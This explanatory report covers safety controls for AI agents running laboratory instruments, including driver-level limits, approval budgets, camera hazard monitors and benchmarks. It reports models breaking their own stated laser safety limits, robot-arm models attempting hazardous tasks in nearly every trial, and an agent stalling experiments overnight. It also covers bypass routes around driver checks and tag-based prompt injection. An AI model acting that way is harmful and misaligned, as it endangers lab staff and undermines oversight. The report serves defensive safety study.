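The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, whereas a random order would take 14.5 injections on average. At 15 minutes per injection, that saves nearly two hours, though the agent's reasoning added 10 to 24 minutes per campaign for budgets of 8 to 24 injections. With 12 injections or more, it ranked all six oxidants correctly every time. A strict limit therefore made the agent only slightly less useful, as long as it allowed at least eight injections.

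Random order is a weak baseline, as the team acknowledges. On this plate, a simple rule would have done about as well as the agent. Measuring the largest dose of each oxidant first, row by row, reaches the best well on the fifth injection, or on the sixth after repeating a failed one. That rule is easy to choose with hindsight, and it would do worse on a plate where a smaller dose worked best. The agent was also asked to find the best dose of every oxidant, as well as the overall winner. Even so, the replay shows that the agent was competent within its limits, but not that a laboratory needs a language model for this job.

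A fairer comparison would include Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that uses the results so far to pick the next experiment. In *Can we automate scientific reasoning in closed-loop experiments using large language models?*, Cissé, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on two benchmark problems and found that combining a model with Bayesian optimisation beat Bayesian optimisation alone. Models working without it did best when they chose one experiment at a time, as the Toronto agent did. These results give some reason to expect that the agent would do about as well as Bayesian optimisation, but the Toronto team has not yet run the comparison.

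The size of the budget also affected how the agent searched. In the one replay with 28 injections, enough for every well, it went through the plate in order and did not measure the best well until the 21st. With fewer injections, it chose the wells it expected to be most informative. If this holds up in further trials, a tight limit could make an agent faster as well as safer.

### From measuring samples to making them

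The trial mainly tested whether the checks kept an agent that was trying to do its job from acting without a person's permission. They mostly did, and the one clear failure came from the way people changed the limits. The agent never tried to get around the checks, so the trial did not show whether they would stop one that did. Containing an agent that deliberately evades checks is a much harder problem, and it is the reason for proposals to seal highly capable AI in a box.

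Physical access is another gap. The agent has to go through the laboratory's services, but a person can run the instrument directly in the manufacturer's software, as the late refusal showed. People need some way to work on their own equipment, but any program that gained the same access would avoid all four checks. Limits inside the instrument's driver could cover that route too.

The stakes were also low. The reactions had finished, each had a volume of only 0.2 millilitres, and the worst likely outcome was a wasted sample or a lost night on the instrument. The team says its checks control which actions reach the instrument but do not assess whether an experiment is hazardous. It suggests adding El Agente Seguro, a chemical-safety agent from the same group, to assess hazards before anyone approves a campaign. That would help the person reading the approval card, but part of the safety case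 would then depend on another language model's judgement.

The group has some experience with agents that start reactions. In *La Agente Óptima*, an agent directed a robot called RoboChem-Flex through 23 valid experiments over five days, some of them overnight and unattended. A separate service on the robot's computer checked each request against what the equipment could do at that moment. For example, the operator's settings file allowed any lamp brightness from 0% to 100%, but the lamp had only five settings, and the agent restricted its plan to those. The agent also set up a supervisor program to halt the campaign after five failed or empty results in a row, which would suggest a broken instrument.

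These checks are sensible, but they too mostly test whether the equipment can carry out a request. A valid lamp setting can still be wrong for the particular mixture. *La Agente Óptima* recommends that, as agents gain more access to equipment, laboratories keep them within fixed interlocks and require explicit human authorisation.

The Toronto team's next step is to let its agent choose each new condition to prepare, with a person or approved machinery doing the mixing. The approval card would then need different limits, such as which ingredients may be combined, how much of each, and how fast. A budget of 30 reactions would not limit the heat that any one of them could release, whereas a budget of 30 injections does cap the instrument time an agent can waste.

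## The Model Hardware Standard: safety limits inside device drivers

A laboratory can put safety limits in the driver, the software that translates general commands into commands for a particular device. These limits then apply to every program that uses the driver, including programs that would bypass checks like Toronto's.

On 27 August 2026, the AI company Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard (MHS), a common design for such drivers. It began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research centre of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Anthropic promotes MHS mainly as a way to save time, saying it cuts the work of connecting a laboratory's machines from weeks or months to hours or minutes. The standard also includes the safety limits.

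### From a sentence to a limit

An MHS driver offers simple commands that read a value, such as a temperature, or write one, such as a new temperature setting. It also holds tags, which are notes in ordinary language about facts that are not in the code, such as the weight of a robot arm. Users write the tags themselves or answer an AI agent's questions about their equipment.

The driver uses the tags to generate a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits the driver will enforce. The agent reads this file and operates the device through the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting AI models to software tools), by typing commands, or by writing code.

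Suppose a user writes that a hotplate must stay below 80 °C. If an agent later requests 95 °C, the driver should refuse, whichever of the three routes the request took.

Vendors, as well as users, can set limits. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude*, a vendor can specify the speeds and angles an AI may use with a heavy robot arm. The public documents do not specify which limit applies if the vendor's and the user's differ.

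QuEra, which took part in the preview, gives the clearest account of enforcement. Its *Holding the Light* (2026) places the limits, interlocks and emergency stops "at the hardware interface, independent of the model". That is the right place for them, since an agent that misunderstands an experiment still cannot exceed the limits. QuEra's press release (2026) adds that agents work within these limits "by default", but does not say who can change the default.

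The public documents also don't explain what happens if a tag is wrong. Anthropic's announcement doesn't identify anyone who checks the tags or describe any test of the finished file against the real device. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), an academic review, points out that a common driver cannot determine accurate limits itself or guarantee that the tags are complete. The driver would presumably enforce a mistyped number, as Toronto's software would. If the user forgot to enter a limit, the driver might not enforce one.

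Turning sentences into limits can introduce more errors, as happened with LabGuard's translator, although a current model would probably do much better. The simplest precaution is for someone who knows the equipment to read the reference file before an agent uses it.

Outsiders cannot settle these questions by reading the standard. The IT company noze's detailed summary of the pilots, *Model Hardware Standard*, found no public specification, conformance tests or written security model on 29 August. MHS was still a research programme when the instrument maker Waters joined it in October (Waters, 2026).

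### When the device's limit is too high for the experiment

*I Gave Claude a Laser*, an experimental physicist's home-built test, gives a good reason to enforce limits outside the model. The test did not use MHS, but its setup was similar. Claude Opus 4.5 controlled a power supply connected to a cheap laser diode and had to estimate the current at which the diode starts to lase, without letting it lase.

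Warnings about eye injuries did not help. When Claude was asked to plan first, it wrote sensible safety procedures and then broke them, often in its first step. It succeeded properly only once, when the prompt gave the likely range of the threshold, the right voltage and a maximum light level. Another prompt with the same maximum but no likely range led to three violations in one run. The test was small and the model is now old, so newer models may well follow such instructions better.

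The test also shows that enforcing the software's advertised limits is not enough, because the current limit that matters depends on what is plugged into the power supply. The software advertised a range of 0 to 5 amps, but the diode began to lase at roughly 0.01 amps. A driver that enforced the 5-amp limit would have allowed all of Claude's violations.

Chemistry has the same problem. A hotplate may safely reach a temperature that would boil the solvent in the flask on it. A laboratory that relies on driver limits therefore needs to review them whenever the set-up changes, or add a second, tighter set for each experiment.

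Driver limits, like the limits built into the Hein Lab's machines, can miss dangerous combinations of operations. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that an AI may combine individually permitted operations into an unsafe sequence.

### Six faults at Carnegie Mellon

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University used MHS to connect a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robot arm and cameras across three computers. They wrote the drivers and the coordination software in about eight hours, according to noze.

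They then staged six faults: a missing plate, a rotated plate, a busy reader, a disconnected camera, an unreachable device, and an active emergency stop. The system blocked all six before anything moved. Digital Trends' *Anthropic previews new standard to streamline AI-to-machine connections* credits MHS with this, but it is unclear how much of the checking happened in the drivers rather than in the coordinating software.

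The result is encouraging because several of these faults involve more than one machine. However, all six concern equipment that was not ready. None involved a wrong tag or a request to exceed a declared limit, so the trial did not test the most distinctive part of MHS.

The main experiment measured how a response changes with concentration, using a dye in place of a drug. The agent, powered by Claude Opus 4.8, found that its first curve fitted poorly because the readings saturated at high concentrations. It threw the plate away, halved the top concentration from 200 to 100 micrograms per millilitre and ran the experiment again, with no human input.

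A human scientist would probably have done the same. But *Who Gave the AI Control of the Laboratory?*, an essay on the elmerdata.ai blog, notes that the published account does not describe which settings the agent could change, what materials it could use up or when it had to ask permission. Equipment limits cannot settle these matters. An agent could throw away an irreplaceable sample while every machine stayed within its safe range. The laboratory would also need something like Toronto's approved campaign limits.

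### Foam at Genentech

The biotechnology company Genentech used MHS for a routine test of how much protein a sample contains. Claude had to find good pipetting speeds for water and for a thicker protein solution. It settled on about 140 microlitres per second for water and 10 for the protein solution, speeds that Genentech's automation experts considered reasonable.

Bubbles in the protein solution caused an error. Claude treated it as a software problem and retried in the same well with different settings, which stirred up more foam. Researchers had to explain that the problem was physical and that the way to fix it was to move to a clean well and mix less. Claude retained this for the rest of the run, and the team saved the lesson as reusable instructions.

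A limit on the number of retries in one well would have stopped these retries, but a limit on pipetting speed might not have, since each retry could be harmless to the machine. Setting a retry limit requires no understanding of foam, and the limit would also help with faults that nobody has diagnosed yet.

### QuEra's script

QuEra builds quantum computers that depend on lasers held at precise frequencies. A disturbance can knock a laser onto the wrong frequency, where it may settle and look stable. An expert takes 5 to 10 minutes to restore the correct frequency. QuEra's earlier recovery script took about 150 seconds and worked 58% of the time.

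QuEra gave the problem to Claude on a test laser, with limits set by people. Four copies of Claude divided the work: one proposed an improvement, one wrote it into the script, one ran the script on the laser, and one read the results and decided what to change. They repeated this hundreds of times overnight.

The resulting script reads the instruments, identifies the kind of disturbance and chooses a recovery. It reports success only if one signal confirms a stable lock and a separate measurement confirms the right wavelength. QuEra tested it on seven kinds of disturbance, 100 times each, and it recovered the laser in 695 of the 700 tests (99.3%). The same problem in the test equipment caused all five failures, and the script did not report any of them as a success. It also recovered from all 43 spontaneous faults during the pilot.

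This script runs without an AI model, which makes it much easier to review. Engineers can read the program, test that exact version hundreds of times and keep it unchanged. An agent that reasons afresh each time may respond differently on the next run, even after hundreds of tests. QuEra's engineers also reviewed each step of the development and decided what counted as proof.

A script can respond only to situations its code covers. If someone replaced a component and the same readings now meant something different, an agent might notice something odd, but the script would follow whichever branch matched the numbers. QuEra's script handles this fairly well because it checks the final result independently and can report failure. A laboratory script needs to do a similar check and leave the equipment in a safe state if the check fails.

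Reasoning at every step can also fail, as it did with Genentech's foam. For a routine task with a clear measure of success, a well-tested script is probably safer. But a script is poorly suited to exploratory chemistry, where an unexpected result may be the reason for doing the experiment.

Agents can also write scripts during their work, which Anthropic suggests for long tasks and for operations too fast for the agent to reason about as they happen. The announcement does not require a person to review such a script before it runs. Because the script consists of driver commands, the driver's limits should still apply to each one, but the agent may not see a problem until many commands have run. Requiring scripts to be tested in simulation and to stop at the first unexpected reading would reduce that risk.

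QuEra also used Claude to tune the laser, and the agent stayed involved throughout the tuning. It tested roughly 12,500 combinations of settings, and the system reversed any that made the laser lose its lock. This trial and error works because a laser, unlike a chemical mixture, can return to its earlier state.

### Repair the fault or wait for a person

Automata (2026), a company that makes laboratory automation systems, used MHS to automate error recovery during a run. In its demonstration, a robot arm went to collect a rack of tubes that was not there. Automata's LINQ software, which would normally have stopped and waited for an operator, called Claude instead. Claude used cameras to find the rack in the centrifuge and proposed moving it to the scanner and repeating the scan. LINQ assessed the proposal and carried it out, a camera confirmed the fix, and the run continued with no human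 involvement.

Automata reports that about 80% of the errors involving its robot arm come from misplaced labware, so this could prevent many failed overnight runs. It also keeps people's hands out of the machine.

But moving the rack corrects only its position. The tubes may have missed a centrifuge spin, had an extra one, or stood at room temperature for hours. A camera cannot detect these problems, and Automata does not describe a check of the samples' history. An operator who returns to a normal-looking run may never ask why the rack was in the wrong place, so the software should at least flag the affected samples.

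QuEra had the opposite problem, because Claude often waited for confirmation before actions it considered even slightly risky. Some experiments sat paused all night, but QuEra preferred this to an agent that was not cautious enough. Waiting only delayed QuEra's work, but it can be dangerous in a chemistry laboratory. RABIT's developers recognised the same danger in stopping.

A project at the University of Washington offers a good compromise for one procedure. An agent monitors a machine that copies DNA and asks the researcher whether to stop. If the researcher says yes, the agent ends the reaction and cools the sample to 4 °C, a safe resting state that the machine already has. Where such a state exists, a laboratory can wait for a person whenever the cause of a fault is unclear, and let software repair only the faults it can fully check.

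### PUDA: named commands and reviewed drivers

A month before the MHS preview, *PUDA* (Ren, Tan and colleagues, 2026) described a system from Singapore with a stricter division of labour between engineers and the AI agent. Engineers write a driver for each machine as a set of named commands, each doing one thing, such as dispensing a given volume. During a run, the agent can choose commands and fill in the numbers, but it cannot rewrite the code that controls the device.

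Before a command reaches a machine, PUDA checks that the command exists and that its inputs are complete, of the right type and within the allowed range. In one use, an agent can vary how much of a thick liquid it dispenses but can't change how the pump works. It dispenses the liquid, reads the weight and adjusts the next volume until it hits the target.

| | MHS | PUDA |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the limits | Tags from users, or vendors' specifications | Range checks in reviewed driver code |
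| What the agent reads | A reference file generated from the tags | A list of commands generated from the driver |
| Can the agent change device code? | Public documents do not say | Not during a run; between runs, subject to review |
| Published safety test | Six staged faults at Carnegie Mellon | None |

PUDA's approach takes more work because an engineer has to write and review each command, but it means that a person has looked at the limits. The public documents on MHS contain no guarantee that anyone has done so.

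The ban on rewriting drivers may be weaker than it sounds, though. Ren and colleagues call it a constraint of timing and procedure, and their smallest set-up runs the agent and the device software on one computer. An agent with broad access to that computer might be able to edit the driver's files. PUDA also supports running the device software on a separate machine. Doing this and denying the agent access to the software's files would enforce the ban technically instead of relying on procedure.

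Ren and colleagues say that PUDA does not guarantee that every possible command is safe. The software in *La Agente Óptima* starts in a simulation-only mode, and using real equipment requires an explicit change of settings. Either system could copy this precaution with little effort.

### What a shared interface puts within reach

Enforcing limits in one place improves on scattered checks like those in the Hein Lab's scripts. A correction to a driver immediately protects every agent and script that uses it. An investigator also has fewer programs to examine after an accident.

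The same interface lets an agent find and operate machines it has never used. At the company Tetsuwan Scientific, the system used a camera to detect bubbles in a tube, then searched the network and found a centrifuge that could remove them, though a person still had to carry the sample there and back. This is useful, but it also means an agent could make a mistake with any device it can discover. A laboratory should limit each agent to a short list of machines for its current task.

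eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) warns that a compromised agent, account or driver could expose connected equipment to unauthorised commands. Anthropic's announcement does not detail how MHS verifies who is giving a command, restricts permissions, protects drivers from tampering or keeps logs. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* says that text from a document or another tool can redirect an agent, which is far more serious when the agent controls equipment. Agents read and trust the text in MHS tags, so the tags need the same protection as code.

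*LAP* (Zhu, Gao et al., 2026) proposes a rival standard with signed descriptions of each instrument's physical limits, so that software can detect tampering. A person's approval of a hazardous step would apply only to one task with specific settings, so permission to heat a flask to 60 °C would not cover 90 °C. The design is untested, and a signature cannot show whether the limits were correct when they were signed.

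Driver limits also don't stop commands that reach a device without going through the driver. Carnegie Mellon's plate reader has no programming interface, so its MHS driver works through the manufacturer's on-screen controls. Any program that used those controls directly would bypass the driver. For anything that could hurt someone, the laboratory still needs interlocks and an emergency stop that work without the driver, the network or the AI.

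European law may force manufacturers to be clearer about who checks the limits. New machinery rules take effect on 20 January 2027. The Next Web argues that a file limiting a robot arm's speed and angles could count as a regulated safety component under these rules. If so, the manufacturer's own declaration of compliance would not be enough for high-risk categories of machinery.

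## Chemist Eye: cameras and an AI model that watch for hazards

A driver can reject an unsafe command, but it has no information about a fire on the next bench or a person who has collapsed beside the robot. Smoke detectors can sense the fire, but they don't normally control mobile robots, so the robots may keep working or even move towards the flames, carrying flammable lithium batteries.

*Chemist Eye* (Munguia-Galeano, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap by the University of Liverpool group behind the 688-experiment mobile robot. The system uses cameras and a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text and answers in text, to monitor the room for hazards. When it detects one, it warns people and moves the laboratory's three mobile robots out of the way.

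### The stations and the map

Chemist Eye uses two kinds of camera station. One has a colour and depth camera, a small computer and two speakers. A fast object-detection program called YOLO finds people in the colour image, and the depth readings show how far away they are. The other has an infrared camera that measures surface temperatures from 20 °C to 400 °C at a spot the user chooses, such as a hotplate.

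The stations send their data over Wi-Fi to a central computer, which draws a map of the laboratory. Each person appears as an anonymous pawn, coloured grey if they are wearing a lab coat, yellow if they are not, and red if they may have had an accident. The map also shows the fixed points that the robots drive between.

The vision-language model answers questions about the people in the camera images, such as whether someone is standing. In an emergency, it also uses the map to choose where the robots should go. If several alarms arrive together, fires take priority over medical emergencies, and both take priority over missing lab coats.

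When someone has no lab coat on, Chemist Eye freezes the robots and plays a spoken reminder. If the person still has no coat on after ten minutes, it messages the laboratory's staff on Slack. Working without a coat can be dangerous. A research assistant at the University of California, Los Angeles, died after a chemical that ignites in air set fire to her sweater in 2008. *The price of a lab accident* (Buntz, 2026) reports that she was not wearing a lab coat, and that an inspection two months earlier had found other researchers without them. A camera can repeat the reminder every day between inspectors' occasional visits.

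Chemist Eye's check for a coat is crude. It counts a coat as present if the model's description of the person contains a word such as "white" or "coat", so a white shirt might pass. It does not yet check for safety glasses or gloves.

### One fire alarm from start to finish

When a hotplate overheats while an infrared station is monitoring it, the temperature reading passes the alarm threshold (55 °C in the tests) and reaches the central computer in about 0.3 seconds. The AI model is not involved in this step.

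Ordinary software then draws safety perimeters around the hot spot and any people, and lists the points on the map outside them. The vision-language model receives a picture of the map, an explanation of its symbols, and the list of points. It replies with one point for each robot, or a zero for a robot that should stay where it is. The software sends the robots to those points, and Chemist Eye posts a Slack message so that people can assess the situation.

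The team set the alarm threshold at 55 °C because a standard hotplate can reach that temperature safely and body heat cannot trigger the alarm. In everyday use, a hotplate meant to run at 80 °C would set it off every time. A laboratory would need a separate threshold for each location, and probably for each stage of an experiment.

Chemist Eye messages people only after the robots receive their orders, so a slow reply from the model delays the warning. Sending the message first would have no downside. The system also has no connection to the building's fire alarm, even though a siren is much more likely than a Slack message to get somebody's attention at night. The team expects the connection to be easy to add.

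Moving the robots also takes time. In the fire trials, the online model GPT-4o mini took 1.7 to 3.6 seconds to choose their positions. A robot driving 5 metres at half a metre per second would need another 10 seconds. Munguia-Galeano and colleagues acknowledge that a solvent fire can spread within seconds, so the robots would probably not reach safety in time.

An overheating hotplate usually leaves more time to respond, and the most useful response is to turn it off. Chemist Eye's published fire response moves robots and alerts people but does not cut power to the hotplate. A laboratory could add a simple interlock that cuts the power at a set temperature, without waiting for the cameras or the model.

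### From 97% to 88%

The team tested Chemist Eye in six case studies by replaying video they had recorded in the Liverpool laboratory, rather than lighting fires or asking people to act out emergencies near moving robots. The first two studies used 400 images of a person with or without a lab coat, either standing normally or kneeling and crawling to imitate an accident. Two small vision-language models, LLaVA-7B and LLaVA-Phi3, assessed the images without any special training.

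LLaVA-Phi3's accuracy depended heavily on how the team questioned it. When they asked for a yes or no on whether the person was wearing a lab coat, it was right 74% of the time. Asking three questions and searching the answers for keywords raised this to 97.5%. A similar change raised its score on posture from 78% to 97%.

The 97% in Munguia-Galeano and colleagues' 2025 preprint comes from these results. A co-author's page about *Chemist Eye* still gives that figure because it summarises the preprint. Before the paper came out in a journal in April 2026, the team added a harder test with 900 new images of one, two or three people, some of them partly hidden. The models' overall scores fell to between 83% and 90%, and the journal version gives 88% as its main figure for spotting hazards. The paper does not show how this figure was calculated, but it is about the average of the best vision-language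 model's score on each task.

The lower figure is the better guide, since a working laboratory often has several people in it and equipment in the way. The 97% was probably also optimistic because the team chose the keywords after studying the models' answers, apparently to the same images they used for scoring.

Even the 88% figure doesn't show how many errors were of the kind that matters most in practice, so the table separates missed hazards from false alarms in the harder test. It includes a version of YOLO that estimates posture from the positions of body parts.

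| Task and program | Real problems detected | Normal images misjudged | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person on the floor, LLaVA-7B | 98.3% | 25.0% | 18 seconds |
| Person on the floor, LLaVA-Phi3 | 97.1% | 17.0% | 12 seconds |
| Person on the floor, YOLO | 63.3% | 2.3% | 0.009 seconds |
| Missing lab coat, LLaVA-7B | 86.0% | 9.3% | 12 seconds |
| Missing lab coat, LLaVA-Phi3 | 76.7% | 11.0% | 6 seconds |

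The vision-language models rarely missed a person on the floor, but they wrongly flagged about a fifth of the people who were fine. YOLO seldom flagged an upright person as a casualty and struggled to detect people on the floor when part of the body was out of sight.

False alarms could be more common in everyday lab work than these figures suggest. The keywords that indicate an accident include "sitting", "crouching" and "bending", so reaching into a low cupboard might trigger an alert. A false report of a missing lab coat also stops the robots, perhaps while one is carrying a sample that needs to stay cold.

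### Where the 95% comes from

The 95% figure for decisions measures how often the model sent all three robots to suitable places. A trial failed if the robots blocked one another, the model named a nonexistent point, or a robot ended up too close to the danger. The team ran ten trials for each combination of model, map style and instructions.

In the fire trials, the two LLaVA models succeeded in 28 of 80 attempts when they had either no list of points or a list of every point on the map. Some answers put robots close to the fire. When ordinary software had removed the dangerous points from the list, the models succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts.

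The 95% figure comes from the best results with the filtered list. With that list, LLaVA-7B succeeded in 19 of 20 accident trials, while LLaVA-Phi3 succeeded in only 8 of 20. GPT-4o mini later succeeded in 19 of 20 accident trials and 19 of 20 fire trials. With only 20 trials, a model with a true success rate of about 75% could score 19 by luck.

Much of the success therefore comes from the filter. Given a list of safe points, a simple rule could probably assign a different one to each robot and check that the route avoids the fire. The paper does not compare the model with such a rule. It argues that a vision-language model adapts more easily to a new floor plan. That is reasonable, but the filter still needs an up-to-date map.

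A command gate would help here too. Software can easily reject a reply that names a point outside the list or sends two robots to the same place, and then fall back on a default. With this check, a mistake by the model would cause a short delay instead of putting a robot next to a fire.

Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that these models are not yet trustworthy enough to make safety decisions on their own, and that Chemist Eye is not ready for full-scale use. They want it to supplement fire alarms, smoke detectors and emergency shut-offs. The models they tested are small and old by current standards, so a newer one might choose much better positions.

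### What the cameras miss

A room camera cannot detect a colourless gas or the pressure inside a steel vessel. An infrared camera also has trouble measuring the temperature of a liquid in a flask, because ordinary laboratory glass blocks the long-wave infrared light the camera detects. Instead, the camera measures the outside of the glass, which may be much cooler than the liquid if the flask is in a cooling bath.

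Other sensors cover these hazards, but each is useful only if its warning time is longer than the sensor's delay plus the time needed to respond. The warning time is roughly the gap between the alarm level and the dangerous level, divided by how fast the reading is rising. The table gives illustrative figures.

| Hazard | What a camera shows | Better sensor | Illustrative warning time | Time needed to act |
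|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leak of flammable gas | Usually nothing | Gas detector near the likely leak | 18 minutes | Seconds to close a valve automatically, minutes to clear the room |
| Pressure in a sealed vessel | Nothing until the vessel fails | Pressure sensor | 10 seconds | About a second for an automatic valve, minutes for a person |
| Temperature in a reactor | The outer surface | Probe in the liquid | 17 seconds | About a second to stop the feed, longer to cool the contents |
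| Liquid level | The level, if the vessel is transparent and in view | Camera, scales or level sensor | 5 minutes | About a second to stop a pump |

The gas figure assumes a leak of 1 litre per minute into a sealed enclosure of 1 cubic metre, which raises the concentration by about 0.1 percentage points per minute. If the gas can burn at 2% and the alarm is set at 0.2%, the gas reaches the alarm level after about 2 minutes and becomes flammable after about 20, so even a detector that takes half a minute to respond leaves plenty of time. But the calculation assumes that the gas mixes evenly. Close to the leak it may be flammable almost immediately, so the detector's position matters a great deal.

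The vessel's alarm is set 1 bar below the limit, and the pressure is rising by 0.1 bar per second. The reactor's alarm is set 10 °C below the limit, and the temperature is rising by 0.6 °C per second. In both cases, a person alerted through Slack could not arrive in time. The sensor has to trigger the valve directly, and the vessel still needs a relief device in case the pressure rises faster than expected. Closing a feed valve may not be enough if unreacted reagent has built up, as in the Safe-SDL example.

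In the overflow example, a pump adds 10 millilitres per minute to a flask with 50 millilitres of space left. A camera is fast enough here, and even a vision-language model that takes 18 seconds to answer could stop the pump in time.

Gases that displace oxygen are a particular problem for Chemist Eye. Many laboratories use nitrogen to keep air away from sensitive materials, and a nitrogen leak has no colour or smell. Chemist Eye might detect a person who had already collapsed, and its message could then bring a colleague into the same low-oxygen air. An oxygen sensor with a display outside the door would protect both of them. Escaped microorganisms are also invisible to a room camera, and they need methods other than cameras or oxygen sensors.

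### HeinSight: watching the flask instead of the room

Cameras can be more useful when pointed at the experiment. The Hein Lab in Vancouver, where RABIT runs, has developed a series of vision systems called HeinSight. One monitors liquid levels, solid residues, cloudiness and colour during procedures such as distillation and crystallisation, according to Chemistry World's *Computer vision accelerates self-driving reaction workups from being automated to autonomous*.

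*Closed-Loop* (2025) presents a later version, HeinSight 4.0, which also acts on these observations. It identifies the vessel, labels its contents as solid, liquid or air, and tracks cloudiness and colour frame by frame. It uses this information to determine whether, for example, a solid has dissolved. Fixed rules then adjust the stirring or heating.

The developers used HeinSight 4.0 in two pharmaceutical case studies, one on solubility and one on a process that sprays molten material to form solid particles. They also installed it at two institutions with different robots, which is good evidence that it can work in different laboratories. But the case studies were about running experiments well and did not measure how reliably HeinSight detects hazards.

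It could still detect problems that the safety systems described earlier miss. If a flask should be clear but still contains a lot of undissolved solid, a camera may reveal a build-up of unreacted material that a thermometer misses. A camera could also have caught the RABIT bug that let the experiment continue without a vial.

HeinSight uses AI to interpret the image, then applies fixed rules to decide what to do. This is probably safer than Chemist Eye's approach, where a model also chooses the robots' positions, because engineers can test fixed rules in advance, as they can with QuEra's script.

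### Taking the current step into account

Whether a scene is dangerous often depends on the stage of the experiment. A hot flask is normal while a reaction is heating but worrying after it should have cooled. *A Multimodal Framework Integrating Procedural Texts and Visual Perception* (Xu and Zhao, 2026) describes a monitoring system that takes the stage into account.

The system first compares a video clip with written protocols to identify the experiment and its current step. It then looks up the safety rules for that step and finds the relevant equipment in the clip. Finally, a vision-language model writes a report that cites the rules and the visual evidence.

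On videos of molecular biology work, this raised the average score to 0.64, from 0.44 for a system that used only the video. The missing rate, presumably the share of expected findings that the reports left out, fell from 65% to 33.75%. That is a large improvement, but a system that still misses about a third of what it should find cannot be the main safeguard.

In a self-driving laboratory, the control software already tracks which step the machines are carrying out and can send this to the monitor directly, which removes one source of error. When people do the work by hand, the monitor would still need to work out the step from video.

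### How well AI models recognise laboratory hazards

Chemist Eye uses its models to answer fairly simple questions. Recognising hazards in general is harder, and several benchmarks have measured how well models do it. LabSafety Bench, first released in 2024 and published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026, includes 765 multiple-choice questions and more than 3,000 open-ended ones about laboratory scenarios. *From Sensing to Reasoning*, presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2025, tested whether models could follow laboratory protocols and recognise impossible or unsafe instructions. *LABSHIELD* (Sun, Chi and colleagues, 2026) used photographs taken by a robot in a real laboratory. *LabOPBench* (2026) tested newer models in October.

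| Benchmark | Models tested | Main safety result |
|---|---|---|
| LabSafety Bench | 19 models, including proprietary and open ones | None scored above 70% at identifying hazards |
| *From Sensing to Reasoning* | GPT, Llama, Granite, Gemma, Hermes and LLaVA models | None scored above 80% overall |
| *LABSHIELD* | 33 models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude 4 | Best safety score 53.7 out of 100; people scored 87.3 |
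| *LabOPBench* | Eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 | Best score 50.8% on experiment safety and 47.9% on monitoring |

The scores are not directly comparable, because each benchmark asks different questions and grades them differently. Together they suggest that models are much better at choosing a correct safety answer than at finding the hazards in a scene unprompted. In *LABSHIELD*, GPT-5.2 answered 76.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly but scored only 53.7 for safety when it had to identify the dangers and plan a safe response itself. Sun and colleagues conclude that a good multiple-choice score is a poor guide to safe behaviour in a laboratory.

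The test covers 164 tasks at a workbench, a fume hood and a sink, with views from the robot's head, torso and wrists. GPT-5.2 found 70% of the unsafe factors that experts had marked, but only 42% of the factors it listed were on the experts' list. Some of the others may have been real hazards that the experts left out. If a monitor raised an alarm for every factor GPT-5.2 listed, more than half of the alarms would be for factors the experts hadn't marked.

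GPT-5.2 also underestimated the risk in 33% of the more dangerous tasks and Gemini 3 Pro in 23%, compared with 5.5% for people. One cause was that the models focused more on solid, high-contrast objects than on transparent glass containers. Sharper images helped the models that Sun and colleagues examined more closely, and views from the robot's wrist gave useful detail. A laboratory that relies on one distant ceiling camera may therefore get worse results than the benchmark suggests.

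*LabOPBench* shows that the problem persisted in newer models. It gives each model two scores. On experiment safety, GPT-5.5 scored 42.9% and 50.8%, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 33.3% and 40.5%. The tests are small, with 21 questions on safety and 16 on monitoring, so the ranking of the models means little. Claude Opus 4.7 scored about 86% on the benchmark's questions about experiment notes, so its low scores don't reflect a general inability to handle laboratory work.

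Both models are now behind the newest ones, which may recognise hazards considerably better but won't necessarily act on what they recognise. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports a September 2026 test in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra controlled robot arms. The models were given four hazardous tasks, including pouring two incompatible cleaning products into one cup, and attempted them in 158 of 160 trials. The test measured obedience and included no question about whether the tasks were dangerous. Still, it gives a laboratory a good reason to keep the monitor separate from the agent that runs the experiment, and to instruct the monitor to look for hazards instead of completing the task.

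It may also be possible to improve a monitor without waiting for a better model. In *Toward Autonomous Laboratory Safety Monitoring with Vision–Language Models*, Roy-Chowdhury and Song (2026) created 1,207 artificial images of laboratory scenes, each with a structured description of the objects and their relationships. A method based on this structure nearly doubled the scores of Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 on the artificial images and roughly tripled them on a small set of real ones. The score falls when a model misses hazards or raises false alarms, so a model cannot improve it by flagging everything.

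Giving a model more to read is less dependable. *Contextual Distraction* (2026), a commentary on the LabSafety Bench paper, highlights that paper's finding that models often gave worse safety answers after receiving documents to consult. Xu and Zhao's system also looks up written rules, yet it improved, possibly because it retrieves only the rules for the current step and so gives the model less irrelevant text.

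### Nine real alarms and two hundred false ones

Real emergencies are rare, so even a low false alarm rate is a serious problem. Suppose a monitor makes 10,000 checks, and 10 of them show a real hazard. If it detects 88% of hazards, it catches about 9. If it also raises a false alarm in 2% of the 9,990 normal checks, it produces about 200 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 24 is real.

LLaVA-Phi3 needed 12 seconds per check in the harder posture test, so 10,000 checks in a row would take about 33 hours. At a 2% false alarm rate, staff would get a false alarm every ten minutes. That rate is generous, because LLaVA-Phi3 misjudged 17% of the upright people in that test. If each mistake raised an alarm, 10,000 checks would produce about 1,700 false alarms.

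The Berlinguette Lab in Vancouver, for example, gave up its safety sensors partly because of false alarms. Its staff still worried about injuries and damage to expensive equipment, and they told Wattoo and colleagues that the laboratory needed more protection. A monitor that catches 7 out of 10 hazards and rarely interrupts anyone may protect a laboratory better than one that catches 9 but interrupts people often, because staff are less likely to switch it off.

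One remedy is to raise an alarm only after two positive checks in a row. If the errors were independent, this would cut false alarms from 200 to about 4 and detected real hazards from about 9 to about 8. But the errors are not independent, because a person standing half behind a robot will probably look much the same 12 seconds later, and the model will probably make the same mistake.

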